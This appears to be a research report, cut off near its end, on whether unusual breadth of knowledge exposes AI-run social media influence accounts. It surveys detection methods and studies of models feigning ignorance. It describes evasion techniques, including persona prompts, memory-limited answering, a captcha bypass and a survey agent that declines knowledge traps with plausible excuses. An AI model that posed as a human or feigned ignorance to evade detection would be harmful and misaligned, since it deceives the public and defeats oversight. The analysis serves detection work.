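# Breadth of knowledge as a sign that an influence account is run by AI

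## What an AI-run account is, and why its knowledge might give it away

An influence operation is an organised attempt to shift opinion while hiding who is behind it. Governments, political movements and firms for hire run such operations on social media, often through accounts that pose as ordinary people. Many operators now use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write the posts, and some let a model run the accounts. Platforms, journalists and researchers look for signs that distinguish these accounts from ones run by people, and breadth of knowledge may be one. A language model trains on the writing of millions of people about nearly everything. No person is well informed on so many subjects, so sound answers from one account on probate law, beekeeping and Hungarian grammar might point to a model.

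In an early case, in October 2020, an account named thegentlemetre spent a little over a week answering questions on AskReddit, a Reddit forum where more than 30 million users could ask the public anything. The posts were written by GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had so far opened only to a limited group. The account posted about once a minute, according to The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020), and Gizmodo found long replies that sometimes arrived within a minute of the question. The account posted a story about a colony living in elevator shafts, an argument that Cthulhu is the perfect monster, and a claim that the Illuminati control human history. In a thread for people who had once been suicidal, it made up a story about parents, teachers and friends who had helped. That reply had 157 upvotes and some heartfelt answers when The Next Web looked.

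Some users called the account a bot, and its exposure began when one of them asked how anyone could post "so many large, deep posts so rapidly", as quoted in The Independent's *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week* (2020). Philip Winston, a software engineer, read through the posts, thought they resembled GPT-3's output and suggested this on a Reddit forum about the model. A user there called Wiskkey matched the posts' structure to Philosopher AI, an app built on GPT-3. The replies tended to be six paragraphs long, the app's maximum, and the Cthulhu post still had the label "Phil. AI:" in the middle. Murat Ayfer, the app's developer, confirmed the match. Someone had reverse-engineered the iPhone version to skip the captcha that was meant to keep bots out.

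The speed and length of the account's posts raised the suspicion that it was run by AI, and leftovers of the app's formatting nearly confirmed it. The account's range of subjects played no part. Gizmodo mentioned the range only as a good demonstration of what the app could do. Range would have been a weak clue on AskReddit anyway, because the questions there have no common subject and a talkative human regular covers just as many topics. (The Independent reports that the account also posted on AskScience, where knowledge would count for more, but Gizmodo reports that it posted only on AskReddit.) The posts that the press picked out were not especially knowledgeable either. Most were opinion or invention, and a reply about keeping up with the Joneses began, "There is no such thing as Jones, there are only humans."

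### Personas and what they ought to know

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines an influence operation as any secret or deceptive attempt to sway what an audience thinks. Under this definition, the message may be true or false, and the sender may be anyone. Astroturfing is an influence operation that fakes grassroots support for a cause, candidate or product. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* defines political astroturfing as a centrally coordinated campaign whose participants pretend to be ordinary citizens acting independently, with or without automation.

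An account's persona is the invented person it presents, with an age, a job, a home town and a past. Staff of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that interfered in the 2016 US election, posed as Black Americans and as conservative activists. Goldstein and colleagues note that the clues to such personas are often small, such as a misused idiom, a recurring grammatical error, or a backtick where an English speaker would type an apostrophe. In each case the writer lacked something the persona would have had.

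Breadth of knowledge is the opposite kind of sign, something that the writer has and the persona should lack. If a supposed 24-year-old roofer correctly explains the dosing of blood thinners and then the succession crisis of a minor medieval duchy, the account is suspicious because a real roofer of that age would be unlikely to know both. Researchers use the term "knowledge leakage" for cases where a model shows knowledge that the person it is imitating would not have.

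The extra knowledge comes from how a language model works. Given some text, the model estimates which words are likely to come next, picks one, adds it and repeats. Training adjusts it to do this well on an enormous body of writing, which for GPT-3 included years of web crawling, many books and the English Wikipedia. An operator who only wants the model to pose as a chatty roofer still gets the knowledge it learned from all that text. The best reason to take breadth seriously as a sign of AI is that the model has it by default, so the operator has to do something to hide it.

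Errors can still give an AI-run account away, though. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, point out that thin training data in African languages can lead to factual and cultural errors that make a synthetic persona easier to spot. A model that knows too much for its persona in English can know too little for it in a language with little text online.

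### From polished posts to accounts that a model runs

People use AI models on social media to very different degrees. At the light end, someone writes a post and has a model correct the grammar, so the facts and opinions are still the author's own. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such tools might even help more people take part in civic life by overcoming language barriers, provided their use is openly disclosed and they don't impersonate anyone.

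In operations that rely more heavily on AI, staff publish text that a model wrote. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes people working for Russian state media who used its model Claude as a sub-editor and content writer. One post on Sputnik Africa's X account matched Claude's text exactly. In these newsrooms, people still chose the stories and supplied the source material, and professional editors ran the pipeline.

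In this report, an AI-run account is one where a model reads other people's posts, chooses a response and writes it, and software publishes the result with little or no human review. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a close example. A commercial operator had more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook, each with a persona, and Claude decided whether a given persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral.

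It isn't always clear whether AI or a person runs an account, and that can change within a week. After Ayfer closed the loophole in Philosopher AI that thegentlemetre had been using, the account came back with one-sentence replies, which Gizmodo's writer thought a person had typed.

Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues propose four levels for classifying whole campaigns. At the first, people use models to produce or translate messages. At the second, people still largely direct networks of distinct personas. At the third, agents adjust their messages and targets to the response they get. At the fourth, "swarms" revise their own intermediate goals. The researchers found no clear evidence in 2026 of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale, and they expect mixtures of human and machine work to be the more immediate problem.

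A model's breadth of knowledge is most likely to show when it replies to whatever comes up, because nothing holds it to one subject. Staff who feed a model the day's talking points about Moldova will publish posts about Moldova, and the model's knowledge of organic chemistry will never show. Broad knowledge can also appear on an account that is not AI-run, since a person with a chatbot open in another window can answer on anything.

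### Text, account and campaign

People discussing fake accounts tend to conflate three questions: whether a machine wrote the text, whether a machine runs the account, and whether the account belongs to a covert campaign. A yes to any one of them does not answer the other two.

When someone posts in a second language and mentions that a model translates for them, a machine wrote the text, but a person runs the account and there is no campaign. A machine both wrote thegentlemetre's posts and ran the account, but none of the three outlets reported a sponsor or a cause. An old-fashioned botnet can be fully automated and part of a campaign while reposting only what a human propagandist wrote.

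In a harder case from October 2026, Russian operatives set up a bogus research organisation, the Social Research Center, as part of a covert campaign in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that they recruited local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for, and that much of the published material seemed to be those people's own research. The operators used ChatGPT for other jobs, such as fabricating leaked documents. Anyone who tested the center's articles for machine authorship would mostly have found sincere human work.

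Unusual breadth of knowledge most directly suggests that a model supplied an account's content. It is weaker evidence that a model runs the account, because a person could be copying text from a chatbot. It is almost no evidence of a campaign, which has to be established from other facts, such as who pays, who coordinates the accounts and what they promote.

### Breadth of what?

Knowledge breadth is the number of unrelated subjects on which an account can post correctly and in detail. Measuring it requires checking whether the posts are correct.

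Topic breadth is the number of different subjects or communities in which an account posts, whether or not what it posts is correct. It is much easier to measure than breadth of knowledge because a program can count it from the posting history alone. But it is a poor substitute, since someone can post in forty communities and know little about any of them.

Breadth of claimed identity is the number of different people an account has claimed to be, such as a nurse, a landlord and a veteran in different threads. The AI accounts that researchers secretly ran on r/ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit, used many invented identities. Contradictions between an account's claimed identities would be equally strong evidence of deception whether a person or a model runs it.

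Thegentlemetre posted on many topics, in large part because the forum covered many topics. It claimed at least one invented life history. Its breadth of knowledge is unknown because nobody tested it.

The hypothesis is that correct, detailed posts on many unrelated subjects are so much more common in AI-run accounts than in human ones that they help to tell the two apart. The strength of this sign can be measured with a likelihood ratio, which is the share of AI-run accounts that show the sign divided by the share of human accounts that show it. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all AI-run accounts show it. If one human account in a hundred does too, the ratio is 50 and the sign is strong. If one in four does, because people look things up or ask a chatbot before they post, the ratio is 2 and the sign is barely useful. The ratio can also fall because fewer AI-run accounts show the sign,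 as when operators keep their accounts to a few subjects or instruct the model to pretend not to know things.

### How investigators proposed to find language models in 2023

The idea that broad knowledge could reveal an AI-run account did not come from early work on detection. In June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's release, *Finding Language Models in Influence Operations* (Goldstein and Lohn, 2023) described five ways to establish that a covert campaign was using a language model.

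Two of these methods rely on the posts. People can spot machine text by eye, which at the time mostly meant finding refusal messages that careless operators had published. One anonymous researcher had found thousands of accounts posting "I'm sorry, I cannot generate inappropriate or offensive content." Goldstein and Lohn expected operators to filter out these messages, and they thought the accounts caught this way were probably the most poorly made. Software can also look for statistical patterns in word choice, or for a watermark, a hidden pattern that the model's provider adds to the text. Detectors based on word choice had already led to false accusations against students, and a propagandist can remove a watermark by having a weaker model paraphrase the text.

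The other three methods look for evidence outside the posts. Journalists can take jobs inside propaganda outfits, as Lyudmila Savchuk did at the Internet Research Agency in 2015, or interview the people who work there. Interviews can also supply decent evidence that a group is not using AI models, which is hard to get otherwise. AI companies can watch their own services for suspicious use and search their logs for text from networks that platforms have removed. Anthropic's 2026 report, which covers nine influence operations, is an example of this method. Goldstein and Lohn foresaw that propagandists would limit its reach by moving to open models that nobody monitors. Intelligence agencies can break into the operators' systems, though they face tight restrictions on domestic targets and will not publish everything they find.

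Goldstein and Lohn called the list neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and it doesn't include what an account knows. The nearest item is spotting machine text by eye, by which they meant judging how the text reads and looking for telltale phrases. A test of knowledge would be a third method that works from the posts, and it would share the weakness they saw in all such methods, that propagandists adapt. The obvious way to adapt to this test is to instruct the model to show a narrower range of knowledge.

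## Can a language model pretend not to know things?

An operator can tell a model to know less by adding one sentence to the prompt. For the supposed roofer, the operator might add that he left school at sixteen and has never opened a history book. Researchers have tried many instructions like this to make models stand in for pupils when a teacher tries out an exam, for readers when an editor tries out an article, or for consumers in a survey. A stand-in that gets everything right is useless for these purposes. None of the researchers simulated a propagandist or a fake account, but their results still bear on AI-run accounts because they used the same method of describing a person to a model and hoping for the answers that person would give.

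### Why the knowledge stays

A prompt that describes a roofer makes some continuations more likely, but it doesn't change what the model has learned. The persona will look ignorant only if a wrong or blank answer becomes the most likely one. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts models with human learners, arguing that a model cannot "unknow" a way of solving a problem, so expert habits shape its answers even when it plays a novice.

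Training the model to be helpful seems to make the pretence harder. A model that has only learned to predict the next word is called a "base" model. Developers then train it again to follow instructions and give useful, accurate answers, a step known as instruction tuning. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe a base model as a mixture of speakers. In their formula, the probability of an utterance u after a conversation c is

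p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here z is the speaker's hidden state (beliefs, mood, goals), p(z | c) is how likely that kind of speaker is given the conversation so far, and p(u | c, z) is how likely such a speaker is to say u. If the conversation could have come from many kinds of people, the replies vary about as much as people's replies do. Kang and colleagues argue that instruction tuning makes the personality in z largely independent of the conversation. The assistant, a well-informed speaker eager to be useful, then dominates whatever persona the prompt describes.

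Their experiments tested conversation rather than knowledge, but they show tuned models volunteering information. They had seven open models, each in a base and a tuned version, continue real dialogues. In one set, a person planned a trip with an assistant while holding a private list of preferences. When one assistant opened by asking how the user was, the real person said they were fine, and so did a base model. A tuned model said it was in town for the day and wanted COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Tuned models stated three to seven times as many preferences per message as people or base models did, though part of the gap arose because they copied the wording of their brief, which made their preferences easier to count. An account that volunteered information this way would show more knowledge than anyone had asked for.

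### The crowd that knew the melting point of aluminium

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, made the first clear measurement of the problem while trying to recreate the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that the middle of many people's guesses is often close to the truth. They invented 1,500 people by combining 500 surnames with the titles Mr., Ms. and Mx., then had a series of OpenAI models answer ten general-knowledge questions as each person. They wrote in the prompt that the person could not look anything up and should guess if unsure. Five of the questions came from an earlier study with 52 human participants, whose answers they used for comparison.

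Aluminium melts at 660 °C. The human participants' median guess was 240 °C, and the middle half of their guesses spanned 532 degrees. When the model text-davinci-003 simulated people answering the question, at least half of them said exactly 660. At least half also gave the exact answer to each of the other nine questions, including the number of chromosomes in a dog (78). ChatGPT produced the same results, and GPT-4 differed only in rounding the speeds of sound and light. Aher and colleagues named the effect the "hyper-accuracy distortion".

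They suspected that training for helpfulness and truthfulness had caused it. An older model without that training, davinci, gave a median of 435 °C for the melting point of aluminium, and the middle half of its answers spanned 887 degrees. Later versions, which presumably had more of the training, were more exact. This fits their suspicion, but OpenAI had not published how the versions differed, so another change could be responsible. Davinci did not imitate human ignorance well either, as its typical simulated person thought a human has 12 ribs in total.

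Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, found that language models can pretend to know less than they do. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations based on classic tests of whether a child understands that other people can be wrong. In one test, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out, and his mother moves it to a drawer. Many three-year-olds think Maxi will look in the drawer. The younger the simulated children were, the more mistakes they made and the simpler their sentences were. GPT-4 matched real child development more closely than GPT-3.5, but it was too accurate in some conditions, notably when the prompt gave a transcript of real child speech instead of an age.

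Psychologists have written about this mistake for decades, including the age at which children stop making it, so the training text probably describes both the mistake and the kind of person who makes it. Much less has been written about the gaps in a typical roofer's knowledge, such as the history of minor medieval duchies.

### Simulated pupils and the question of stronger models

A far larger test used 71,789 answers that 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 gave to questions about short texts. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, split the pupils into two halves. The reference half averaged 68.7% correct, and the other half averaged 66.1%. Six models took the same test with a prompt to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old who "may not always answer correctly", and they averaged between 95.6% and 98.5%.

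Random guessing averaged 0.378, but the distribution of its scores was closer to the pupils' than any model's was. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, guessing was at 0.518, the models were between 0.634 and 0.773, and the second half of the real pupils was at 0.006. More capable models also imitated the pupils worse. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.974 against 0.958 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged 0.985 against 0.972 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

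The models had each text in front of them, so the test measured reading and reasoning more than stored knowledge. An AI-run account has to hide both, because its persona can give itself away by following a dense legal argument too easily, even if it never volunteers a fact.

Balog and Bakken tried some simple fixes. Asking the model to answer as a below-average pupil had little effect on one of the two models tested, which still scored far above real children. Randomly changing correct answers to wrong ones matched the children's average, but the errors had almost nothing to do with which questions were hard. Their own method limited the information the model could use. In the version that matched scores better, the model read the text once and wrote down at most four facts, then answered from those facts alone after the software removed the text. The gap to the pupils' average fell from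 0.285 to 0.031 with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but only from 0.287 to 0.129 with GPT-5.4. Even Gemini's simulated pupils got different questions wrong from the real ones. Question difficulty correlated at 0.895 between two halves of the real pupils, but at only 0.304 between simulated and real pupils.

It is unsettled whether stronger models are always worse at pretending not to know things. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied simulated pupils that teachers practise on, each with a written profile of what it knew and misunderstood. The researchers examined 130 conversations, with 3,339 simulated utterances, in which the pupil had departed from its profile at least once. In most departures, the pupil knew too much. Because the researchers chose only conversations with a departure, the figures don't measure how often departures happen overall. They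 then tested five model set-ups on the moments that had led to departures, and the more capable models generally departed from the profile less often. Giving a model more time to reason did not consistently help.

The two results may be consistent. Xu and colleagues' profiles specified which subtraction mistake the pupil should make, and a stronger model is better at following precise instructions. The description "a typical 10-year-old" specifies no mistakes, so a stronger model has no such instruction to follow and answers well. If this explanation is right, an operator would do better to list what the persona gets wrong than to describe the persona as uneducated. However, all the replayed cases were failures of one model, GPT-5.3-chat, which biases the comparison against it.

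GPT-5.3-chat broke the profile more often when the earlier conversation was included. When Xu and colleagues asked it a troublesome subtraction question on its own, it broke the profile 61.7% of the time. They then tried three ways of including the earlier conversation, and it broke the profile between 70% and 90% of the time. Social media accounts also hold conversations, so a persona that passes a quick check before launch could still fail in a long thread.

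### Denying knowledge and acting without it

The Norwegian test had right answers, but most social media posts are opinions, where leaked knowledge is harder to see. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, found a way to measure it. They collected obscure but real products, ingredients, companies and civic organisations, and invented a twin for each with a similar-looking name. Psyllium husk, for example, got the twin "Psyllyer humb". They discarded any twin that one of the models claimed to recognise. The models, playing personas with little knowledge of the field, then rated each item from 1 to 7, for instance on safety or on how likely they were to buy it. A persona that had never heard of either item should rate the two about the same, so a consistent gap suggests that the model's knowledge is leaking into the rating. The experiment included 145,560 trials,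 covering 404 items and five models from two companies.

The researchers used three grounds for treating a persona as ignorant of an item, and only one of them was an instruction:

- They wrote into the prompt that this person had never heard of the item. Real items with a good record still scored 0.324 points above their twins.
- They asked the persona whether it knew the item, then asked for the rating, and kept only the cases where it said no. The gap was 0.391.
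- They asked for the rating first and the question afterwards, again keeping only the noes. The gap was 0.467.

The written instruction left the smallest gap, although the margins of error overlap. In a separate check on two of the models, each persona given the instruction denied knowing the real item in all 96 questions. Without it, the low-knowledge personas claimed to recognise 14.3% of the real items with a good record and none of the invented ones.

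For items with a bad record, the average gap between the real item and its invented twin was only 0.077, but that average hid two opposite effects. For household chemicals and food additives, where the question was close to the documented hazard, personas rated the real item 0.359 below its twin, as if they knew about the hazard. For companies and civic organisations, they rated the real one 0.438 above, perhaps because a company with a poor record still seems more real than one that doesn't exist. Lee and colleagues noticed this split after seeing the data, so it needs a fresh test.

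These gaps are small. With the rating asked first, low-knowledge personas gave good real items 3.89 on average and their made-up twins 3.37, while an expert persona, free to use its knowledge, gave the real items 5.51. The low-knowledge personas therefore held back much of the knowledge the expert showed. The study also had no human comparison. A person who has never heard of psyllium husk might still prefer it to Psyllyer humb because it sounds real, and the researchers accept that some of the gap may come from the names.

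An investigator learns little by asking an account whether it has heard of something, because the denial is the easiest part to fake. Hidden knowledge does affect the account's opinions, but the effect is a third of a point, too small to see in a single post. Detecting it took many ratings and a matched set of invented items.

### From 91.6% to 39.1%

A project on science news shows most clearly how much work it takes to bring a model down to human level. In *KNOWLEDGEGAIN*, Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026) wanted a simulated reader that could estimate how much people learn from an article. Thirty science and engineering undergraduates answered 180 questions about 30 research topics before and after reading about them, and could choose "I do not know". The researchers then built their simulator in steps and recorded the share of each kind of answer.

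| | Correct | Wrong | "I do not know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35.2% | 40.7% | 24.1% |
| Model answering directly | 91.6% | 8.4% | 0% |
| + mixture of five reader personas | 90.2% | 9.8% | 0% |
| + answering from a short memory of the article | 77.6% | 22.4% | 0% |
| + an "I do not know" option | 52.9% | 8.5% | 38.6% |
| + drawing the answer from stated probabilities | 38.2% | 31.0% | 30.8% |
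| Full simulator | 39.1% | 30.5% | 30.4% |

The personas were specific but barely helped. One described a student with very low confidence who knows only the most common everyday facts, and another described a skimmer who often misremembers who did what. Together they lowered the model's score by 1.4 percentage points.

In the next step, the model wrote a short note of what the reader would remember and answered from the note without seeing the article, much as in the Norwegian repair. Its score fell to 77.6%. Adding an "I do not know" option lowered the score by another 25 points, but the model chose that option too often and was still rarely wrong when it did answer. To correct this, the model stated a probability for each possible answer, and the software drew one at random according to those probabilities. The share of wrong answers rose from 8.5% to 31%.

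The 91.6% overstates the starting gap somewhat, because the students could say they didn't know and the early versions couldn't. The 35.2% is also a pooled figure. The students averaged about 21% before reading and up to 80% after reading a news article, and Soós and colleagues don't explain how they combined the results.

The close match at the end also makes the simulator look better than it is, because the researchers tuned its settings to the answers of the same students it was meant to imitate. It matched them in total but much less well question by question, and before reading, it still knew more than they did. One simulated reader's score would look like an ordinary student's, but the particular questions it missed might not.

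### Nescience

Kang and colleagues consider "nescience", or lack of knowledge, one of the hardest human traits to reproduce. People of a given age and education fail at certain things and use certain wrong methods, and a model that knows the right method has trouble failing in the same way. Kang and colleagues find this problem in both base and instruction-tuned models, so avoiding instruction tuning would not solve it. Base models do have an advantage because they learned from text full of real people's mistakes and can repeat many of them, though usually less often than people make them.

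They propose using two models. A base model writes the reply, and a supervising model estimates the probability that someone with the persona's background would know the fact or method in it. The supervisor accepts the reply with that probability. Suppose one roofer in twenty could explain the dosing of blood thinners. The supervisor would accept such a reply one time in twenty, and otherwise tell the base model to try again without that fact. Across many simulated roofers, about one in twenty would then show that knowledge.

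Kang and colleagues have tested only a simpler arrangement, in which the supervisor picks the best of several replies from the base model. This kept most of the base model's variety, but they did not measure what the simulated people knew. They say they are exploring the version for knowledge.

I expect the supervisor to cause problems. It has to know what roofers know, and *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models are poor judges of what students find difficult. Larger models did not reliably do better, and their shared judgement drifted away from that of real students. The second attempt also depends on telling a model not to use a fact, the kind of instruction that left a trace in Lee and colleagues' ratings. Unlike a survey, an influence operation would also have to keep each account consistent over time, so the supervisor would need to remember that this roofer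 didn't know about blood thinners last week.

### What it costs an operator

Some models hide knowledge better than others. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested whether models playing game characters would keep quiet about things the characters could not have heard or understood, such as a conversation in Spanish. The secret was in the prompt rather than learned in training, which should make it easier to isolate. Eleven open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, revealed the secret in most replies, even though most of these models could correctly state what the character had perceived. Five of six proprietary models rarely revealed it, and GPT-6 Sol almost never did. Goldstein and Lohn expected propagandists to move to open models to escape monitoring, but on this evidence those models are worse at hiding what they know.

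The proprietary models were not completely reliable at withholding information. Rearranging the prompt, without changing what the character could hear, raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's leak from zero to 21 percentage points above the level of guessing. Giving the model only what the character had observed reliably fixed the problem. An operator can leave a secret out of a prompt, but has no equally simple way to remove everything a model learned in training.

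Operators with more money could train a model to imitate a particular kind of person. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simulators first on the pooled records of many learners and then on the records of one. In chess, their simulators matched the real player's move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 with a prompt. This took 100,000 pooled records and another 1,000 from each player, though for English it took only 73 from each learner. Influence operations could perhaps collect posts by real roofers in the same way, but posts show what people chose to talk about and seldom what they failed to understand.

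A lone operator with a chatbot can get a persona that says it has never heard of something, but is unlikely to get one that reasons or makes mistakes like an ordinary person. A team with engineers and a sample of real people's answers can probably match those people's overall level of knowledge fairly closely. None of these studies produced a simulated person who was reliably ignorant of the same things as the real one, and the closest attempts needed data on the people they imitated.

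Most operators may never need a model that can pretend not to know things. Readers see only what an account posts, and software that blocks replies outside the persona's trade is much easier to build than a model that feigns ignorance convincingly. That defence is weaker when someone questions the account, particularly with reverse shibboleths, which are tasks that are easy for a model and nearly impossible for most people.

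## Questioning an account to see whether it knows too much

The idea of exposing a machine by its correct answers is as old as the Turing test. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is the person. He considered the objection that the interrogator could set arithmetic problems and the machine "would be unmasked because of its deadly accuracy". Turing replied that a machine built for the game would deliberately make mistakes chosen to confuse the interrogator.

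A specimen conversation earlier in Turing's paper may include a deliberate mistake. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and the witness pauses for about 30 seconds and gives 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing does not comment on the error. He did think that faking mistakes could go wrong, and that a faulty machine would probably reveal its fault by choosing an unsuitable kind of mistake. Some of Balog and Bakken's simulated pupils failed in roughly this way, scoring close to the real children's average but missing different questions.

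A knowledge question can fail to expose a model because the model can't answer it or because the operator has told the model not to. Models have been able to answer most general-knowledge questions for years, so the tests since 2023 are mainly evidence about the second reason.

### Ten seconds to name the state capitals

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Bot or Human?*, proposed FLAIR, a method for catching language models with a single question. They intended it for live chats, such as customer-service lines that attackers might flood with bots. Some questions, such as how often a letter appears in a string of 30 characters, were easy for people and hard for the models of the time. Others were easy for models and hard for people, which makes them early examples of reverse shibboleths.

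The questions that were hard for people tested memory and arithmetic. Some memory questions asked for a complete list, such as the capitals of all the US states, and the researchers attributed an answer to a model if it covered more than 95% of the list (at least 48 of the 50 capitals). Others asked for one obscure fact, such as the weight in grams of the world's heaviest lemon. The arithmetic questions asked for the product of two four-digit numbers, and the researchers accepted any answer within 10% of the correct product.

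Ten people answered ten questions of each type and got 6% of the memory questions and 2% of the multiplications right. Six models got between 93% and 99% of the memory questions and at least 95% of the multiplications right. The models were about 16 times as likely as the people to answer a memory question correctly.

That ratio depends on six correct answers out of a hundred and on a limit of ten seconds per question, which the researchers set so that people could not look anything up. Nobody can type 48 state capitals in ten seconds, so the longer lists tested typing speed as well as memory. The researchers also didn't tell the models to pass for human, so FLAIR measured how well a knowledge question works against an operator who has taken no precautions.

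The questions that were hard for models went out of date first, since such questions stop working when models improve. In the same paper, GPT-4 scored 100% on counting letters and on three similar tasks once it could write a short program to solve them. Knowledge questions stay hard for people and easy for models, but they stop working when operators tell their models to feign ignorance.

### What interrogators ask

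In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the game much as Turing had described it. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants, who took turns as interrogator and as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes and then picked the one that seemed human. An interrogator who guessed at random would be right half the time.

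Across 1,023 games, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it played an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without this persona, when its main instruction was to convince the interrogator that it was human, they picked it 36% of the time. They picked the open model LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time with the persona and 38% without it. They picked ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, which shows that they could spot a weak imitation.

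Interrogators asked knowledge or reasoning questions, the kind Turing had expected, in only 12% of games. They made small talk in 61%, asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%, and asked outright whether the witness was human in 19%.

The interrogators' reasons for their verdicts were also mostly about manner. Linguistic style came up most often (27%), followed by how the conversation flowed (23%). But a witness's lack of knowledge was among the reasons most often associated with a correct verdict. One interrogator judged a witness to be human because they "didn't know something that any AI should know". This is the best evidence from live conversation that knowledge separates people from models, though it comes from humans' ignorance rather than models' expertise.

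Jones and Bergen did not assign strategies at random, so the interrogators who noticed gaps in knowledge may just have been better at the game. They raise this doubt about the most accurate strategies, which were typing something strange, such as random letters, and trying a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions. The undergraduates asked more logic and mathematics questions than the online participants and were more accurate, but they were also more accurate with nearly every other strategy.

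Models can benefit from the same belief that ignorance is a sign of a human. Bergen, quoted in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, said that the models were winning because they made mistakes like a human would, not because they showed knowledge. Interrogators who trust ignorance as a sign will therefore be wrong whenever a model feigns it well. Some made a cruder version of this error with ELIZA, which they took for a person because it was rude or sarcastic and did not fit their idea of an AI.

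Interrogators still could not reliably tell humans from AI when the models were newer and the conversations longer. In a second experiment, Jones and Bergen had 205 online participants talk for a full 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 89 of 150 games, or 59%, and picked LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56%. The number of messages in a game had no effect on accuracy.

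These interrogators also had two advantages over a reader of social media. They could compare the suspect with a real person, and they knew that exactly one of the two was a machine. In earlier experiments, people who judged one witness at a time took GPT-4o with a persona for a human 77% of the time.

Interrogators could also have looked for knowledge that a model lacked. The undergraduates shared a campus with the human witness and could ask about the latest slang or places to eat lunch. Jones and Bergen suggest this may be why the undergraduates did better than the online participants, though even the undergraduates picked GPT-4.5 with a persona as the human over a fellow student in 69% of games. An investigator could ask similar questions of an account that claims a home town, but would need to know the town well enough to judge the answers.

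### An agent that would not quote the Constitution

Most of the evidence on what happens when an operator expects a knowledge test comes from online surveys. Companies pay people small sums to fill in questionnaires, which attracts fraud, and survey researchers have tried reverse shibboleths as a defence. Sean Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested that defence with an AI agent that posed as different Americans. In each test, the agent took on 300 personas whose age, education, income and home state followed census figures.

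Westwood gave the agent six reverse shibboleths. Across all of them, it declined 97.7% of the time. The share of personas that completed each task was:

| Task | Completed |
|---|---|
| Solve a calculus problem | 11.7% |
| Answer an anatomy question | 2.0% |
| Translate a text into Mandarin | 0.3% |
| Quote the US Constitution exactly | 0% |
| Write code in FORTRAN, an old programming language | 0% |
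| Give Chicago's weather in 1978 | 0% |

Westwood's agent attempted few of the tasks, mostly when playing personas with postgraduate degrees, and worded its refusals to suit each persona's education. An investigator who asked it for the Constitution would have received a plausible excuse. FLAIR's undisguised models gave good answers about 16 times as often as people did. Westwood's agent completed only 2.3% of its tasks, close to the 2% and 6% that FLAIR's human participants got right. The tasks differed, so the figures can't give a proper ratio, but they suggest that a reverse shibboleth might be almost useless against a prepared operator.

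The agent did much worse at hiding ordinary knowledge. When Westwood asked it for the capitals of the 50 states, it got 74.8% right. He calls this unrealistically high for a typical respondent and a possible "tell". The scores varied with the personas' education, from 30.0% for those without a high school diploma to 95.5% for those with a postgraduate degree, and personas named their own state's capital 90.7% of the time. However, 95.5% is just above the threshold at which FLAIR would have attributed the list to a model. Westwood judged these scores against what a typical person could be expected to know, so it is uncertain how far above human level they were.

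The two results probably differ partly because of how Westwood prepared the agent. He refined its general instructions on two sets of questions, including those meant to detect superhuman ability, and then left the instructions unchanged for everything else. The 97.7% therefore comes from questions he had prepared for, while the capitals quiz was new. Being asked to recite the Constitution is also an obvious trap, which the agent can avoid with a single refusal. A quiz on state capitals looks innocent and requires 50 separate judgements about what the person it is imitating would know, and models are bad at making these.

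An investigator would therefore learn more from many ordinary questions than from one extraordinary one. Some survey companies already look for respondents who answer too many questions correctly. Verasight's *Solving the existential threat of large language models to online survey research* lists "implausible accuracy" among the company's flags for respondents. Verasight can collect enough answers to see this pattern because its respondents agree to take surveys regularly.

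### Objections from survey researchers

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and those who followed him overstated the threat. One co-author works for Prolific, which supplies survey participants, and Rothschild used to advise the company. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), which published Westwood's article, rejected the reply in May 2026, and the team then posted it as submitted.

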